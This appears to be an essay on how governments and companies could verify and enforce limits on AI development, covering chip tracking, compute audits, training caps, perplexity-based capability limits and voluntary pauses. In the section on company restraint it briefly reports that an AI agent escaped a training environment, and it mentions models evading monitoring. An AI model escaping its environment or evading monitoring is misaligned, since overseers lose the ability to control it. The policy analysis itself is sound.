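**Chip tracking** could start immediately with human inspectors, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). They would visit data centres, count chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive, but each would need a secret digital key to sign its reports, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because a cheat could divide one training run among many small sites. Tracking chips this way would be difficult in China, where many have been smuggled in.

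**Monitoring of computation** works like an audit. The operator logs every job its chips run. Inspectors rerun parts of some jobs in a separate data centre that both sides trust and check that the results match. They then add up the chip-hours and compare the total with the centre's capacity. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the confirmed jobs account for 95% of that, the other 360,000 chip-hours would be enough to run 500 chips all month on forbidden work.

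This audit depends on equipment that did not exist in 2025 or that nobody had tested against a determined opponent. Baker and colleagues list devices to read the traffic between chips, sensors to measure the chips' power use, and shared data centres secure enough for both sides. Scher and Thiergart favour the simpler method of limiting the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128, for example, could exchange data freely with each other but send out only enough to answer customers' questions. That would make it much harder to combine many groups for one training run.

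**Whistleblowers** could expose a secret project without any new technology. Suppose that each person who knows about the project has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that somebody reports it is about 18% if 20 people know and 87% if 200 do. But a government could choose loyal staff and threaten them with prison, so Baker and colleagues are uncertain how well this method would work.

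Most verification methods that governments could use today, such as sending foreign inspectors into data centres, reveal a lot. Less revealing methods, such as secure chips that confirm only an agreed fact, need years of work. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. But if Coe and Vaynman are right, rivals will probably refuse that access. Research on less revealing methods could therefore make possible agreements that neither government would accept now, and each could fund this research without waiting for the other.

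### Matching the form to the threat

Measures against terrorists and accidents that place little burden on either country need little formality, and a treaty would only make their details harder to change. Matching national laws would be enough for screening DNA orders, and an informal understanding would be enough for the incident channel.

**Not releasing dangerous weights** also suits reciprocal restraint. Each government could announce that its companies must not publish the weights of models that score above a certain level on a biological or hacking test, as long as the other does the same. Neither side would need inspectors, because publication is even easier to notice than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. However, a violation can't be undone. If a Chinese company released such a model, Washington could retaliate by letting American companies do the same, but that would give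 terrorists a second model. A better response would hurt only the violator, for example by cutting off its access to rented chips.

**Testing before release** is harder to check. Baker and colleagues give it as an example of a rule that states might want to verify: developers would have to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying a model widely. A rival can see that a company has released a model, but not whether the company tested it honestly. If the weights are public, the rival can repeat the tests, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Otherwise, both sides need to know that the tested model is the one on sale. Nvidia already makes chips with a secure area that could let an approved test run on a model without showing either side the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such chips could withstand a state's hackers, and note that the science of testing is immature. An informal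 understanding on test methods, with published scores, would be a reasonable start because each country benefits from testing its own models anyway.

A cap on training needs a formal agreement far more than the other two do, because it would require each country to give up some of its chance of winning, and violations could stay hidden for months.

### A treaty or a shared limit on capability

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for a training cap. Its draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At about 10^15 operations per second each, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach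 the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

The limits are so severe that the treaty would stop anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025 and used about 4 × 10^24 operations. Small gaps in monitoring could also allow violations. The 500 unexplained chips in the audit above could perform about 1.3 × 10^24 operations in a month, enough to break the ban.

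On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two proposals differ in almost every respect:

| | Draft treaty | Altman and Brockman |
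|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the limit? | Countries, led by the United States and China | AI companies |
| What does it limit? | Training operations and some research | Capability, measured partly by perplexity |
| Where is the first limit? | 10^24 operations | Not stated |
| Who checks? | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Not stated |
| What happens to violators? | Sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of their projects | Not stated |
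| When does it loosen? | When superintelligence can be built safely, perhaps decades from now | As safety methods and human abilities improve |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from vast amounts of writing. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, the pretraining loss.

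Pachocki had proposed limits based partly on this measure the week before Altman and Brockman's post. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but sees three problems with using loss as a limit. One is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks such as writing code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit") reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

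Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening their models. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single such word in the test would make its perplexity infinite, however capable it was. To catch subtler tricks, auditors would have to be able to read a company's training code and data, which is more intrusive than counting chips and would be very hard to arrange between the United States and China.

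Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models pursuing unintended aims. Kaplan would also track a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues agree that perplexity is not enough, but would welcome the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

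Limiting training operations has a similar problem. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's legal definition of a frontier model. A cap at that level would have restrained few of them. Better algorithms keep lowering the number of operations needed for a given ability, so Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research too, although inspectors would find it much harder to detect a new idea than a large data centre.

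A third option is to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, but let them use the rest for safety work or serving customers. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful cases as capability work. That would make it harder for a company to relabel capability research as safety work, but someone would still have to check what the chips were being used for.

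OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever once argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. That is a good reason to doubt that any of this would work. The draft treaty comes close to global surveillance of AI chips, and the newer OpenAI proposal avoids the objection only by leaving open who would check compliance. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist and suggest working towards the treaty in stages, which could begin with the kind of matching steps Osgood described.

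### Restraint by companies

Some American companies have already begun to restrain themselves. OpenAI reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, at "a real competitive cost". *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

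Beijing has little reason to treat companies' decisions to pause as American restraint. If Anthropic waits six weeks and its American competitors don't, the United States may not slow down at all. A company cannot promise that its government won't pay someone else to do the work, and its next chief executive can reverse the policy. It also cannot give China anything in return, such as fewer export controls. A pause by Alibaba would have the same limits, since Alibaba could not stop the Chinese army from training a model.

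Companies also have conflicting interests. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to set the pace of a race Anthropic was winning. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. A company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors, while a law would make them all wait equally long.

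Legislation could turn company restraint into state restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law that includes risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier, but rejects a pause. Lifland objects that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown could not replace an agreement with Beijing.

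Such a law could still be a first step in Osgood's sense. Beijing could see from the text that it applied to every American developer and impose a similar waiting period on Chinese companies. But the waiting period would apply to companies' internal use of their models, which outsiders cannot observe. So each government would have to rely on evaluators inside the other country's laboratories, or on people there who were willing to talk.
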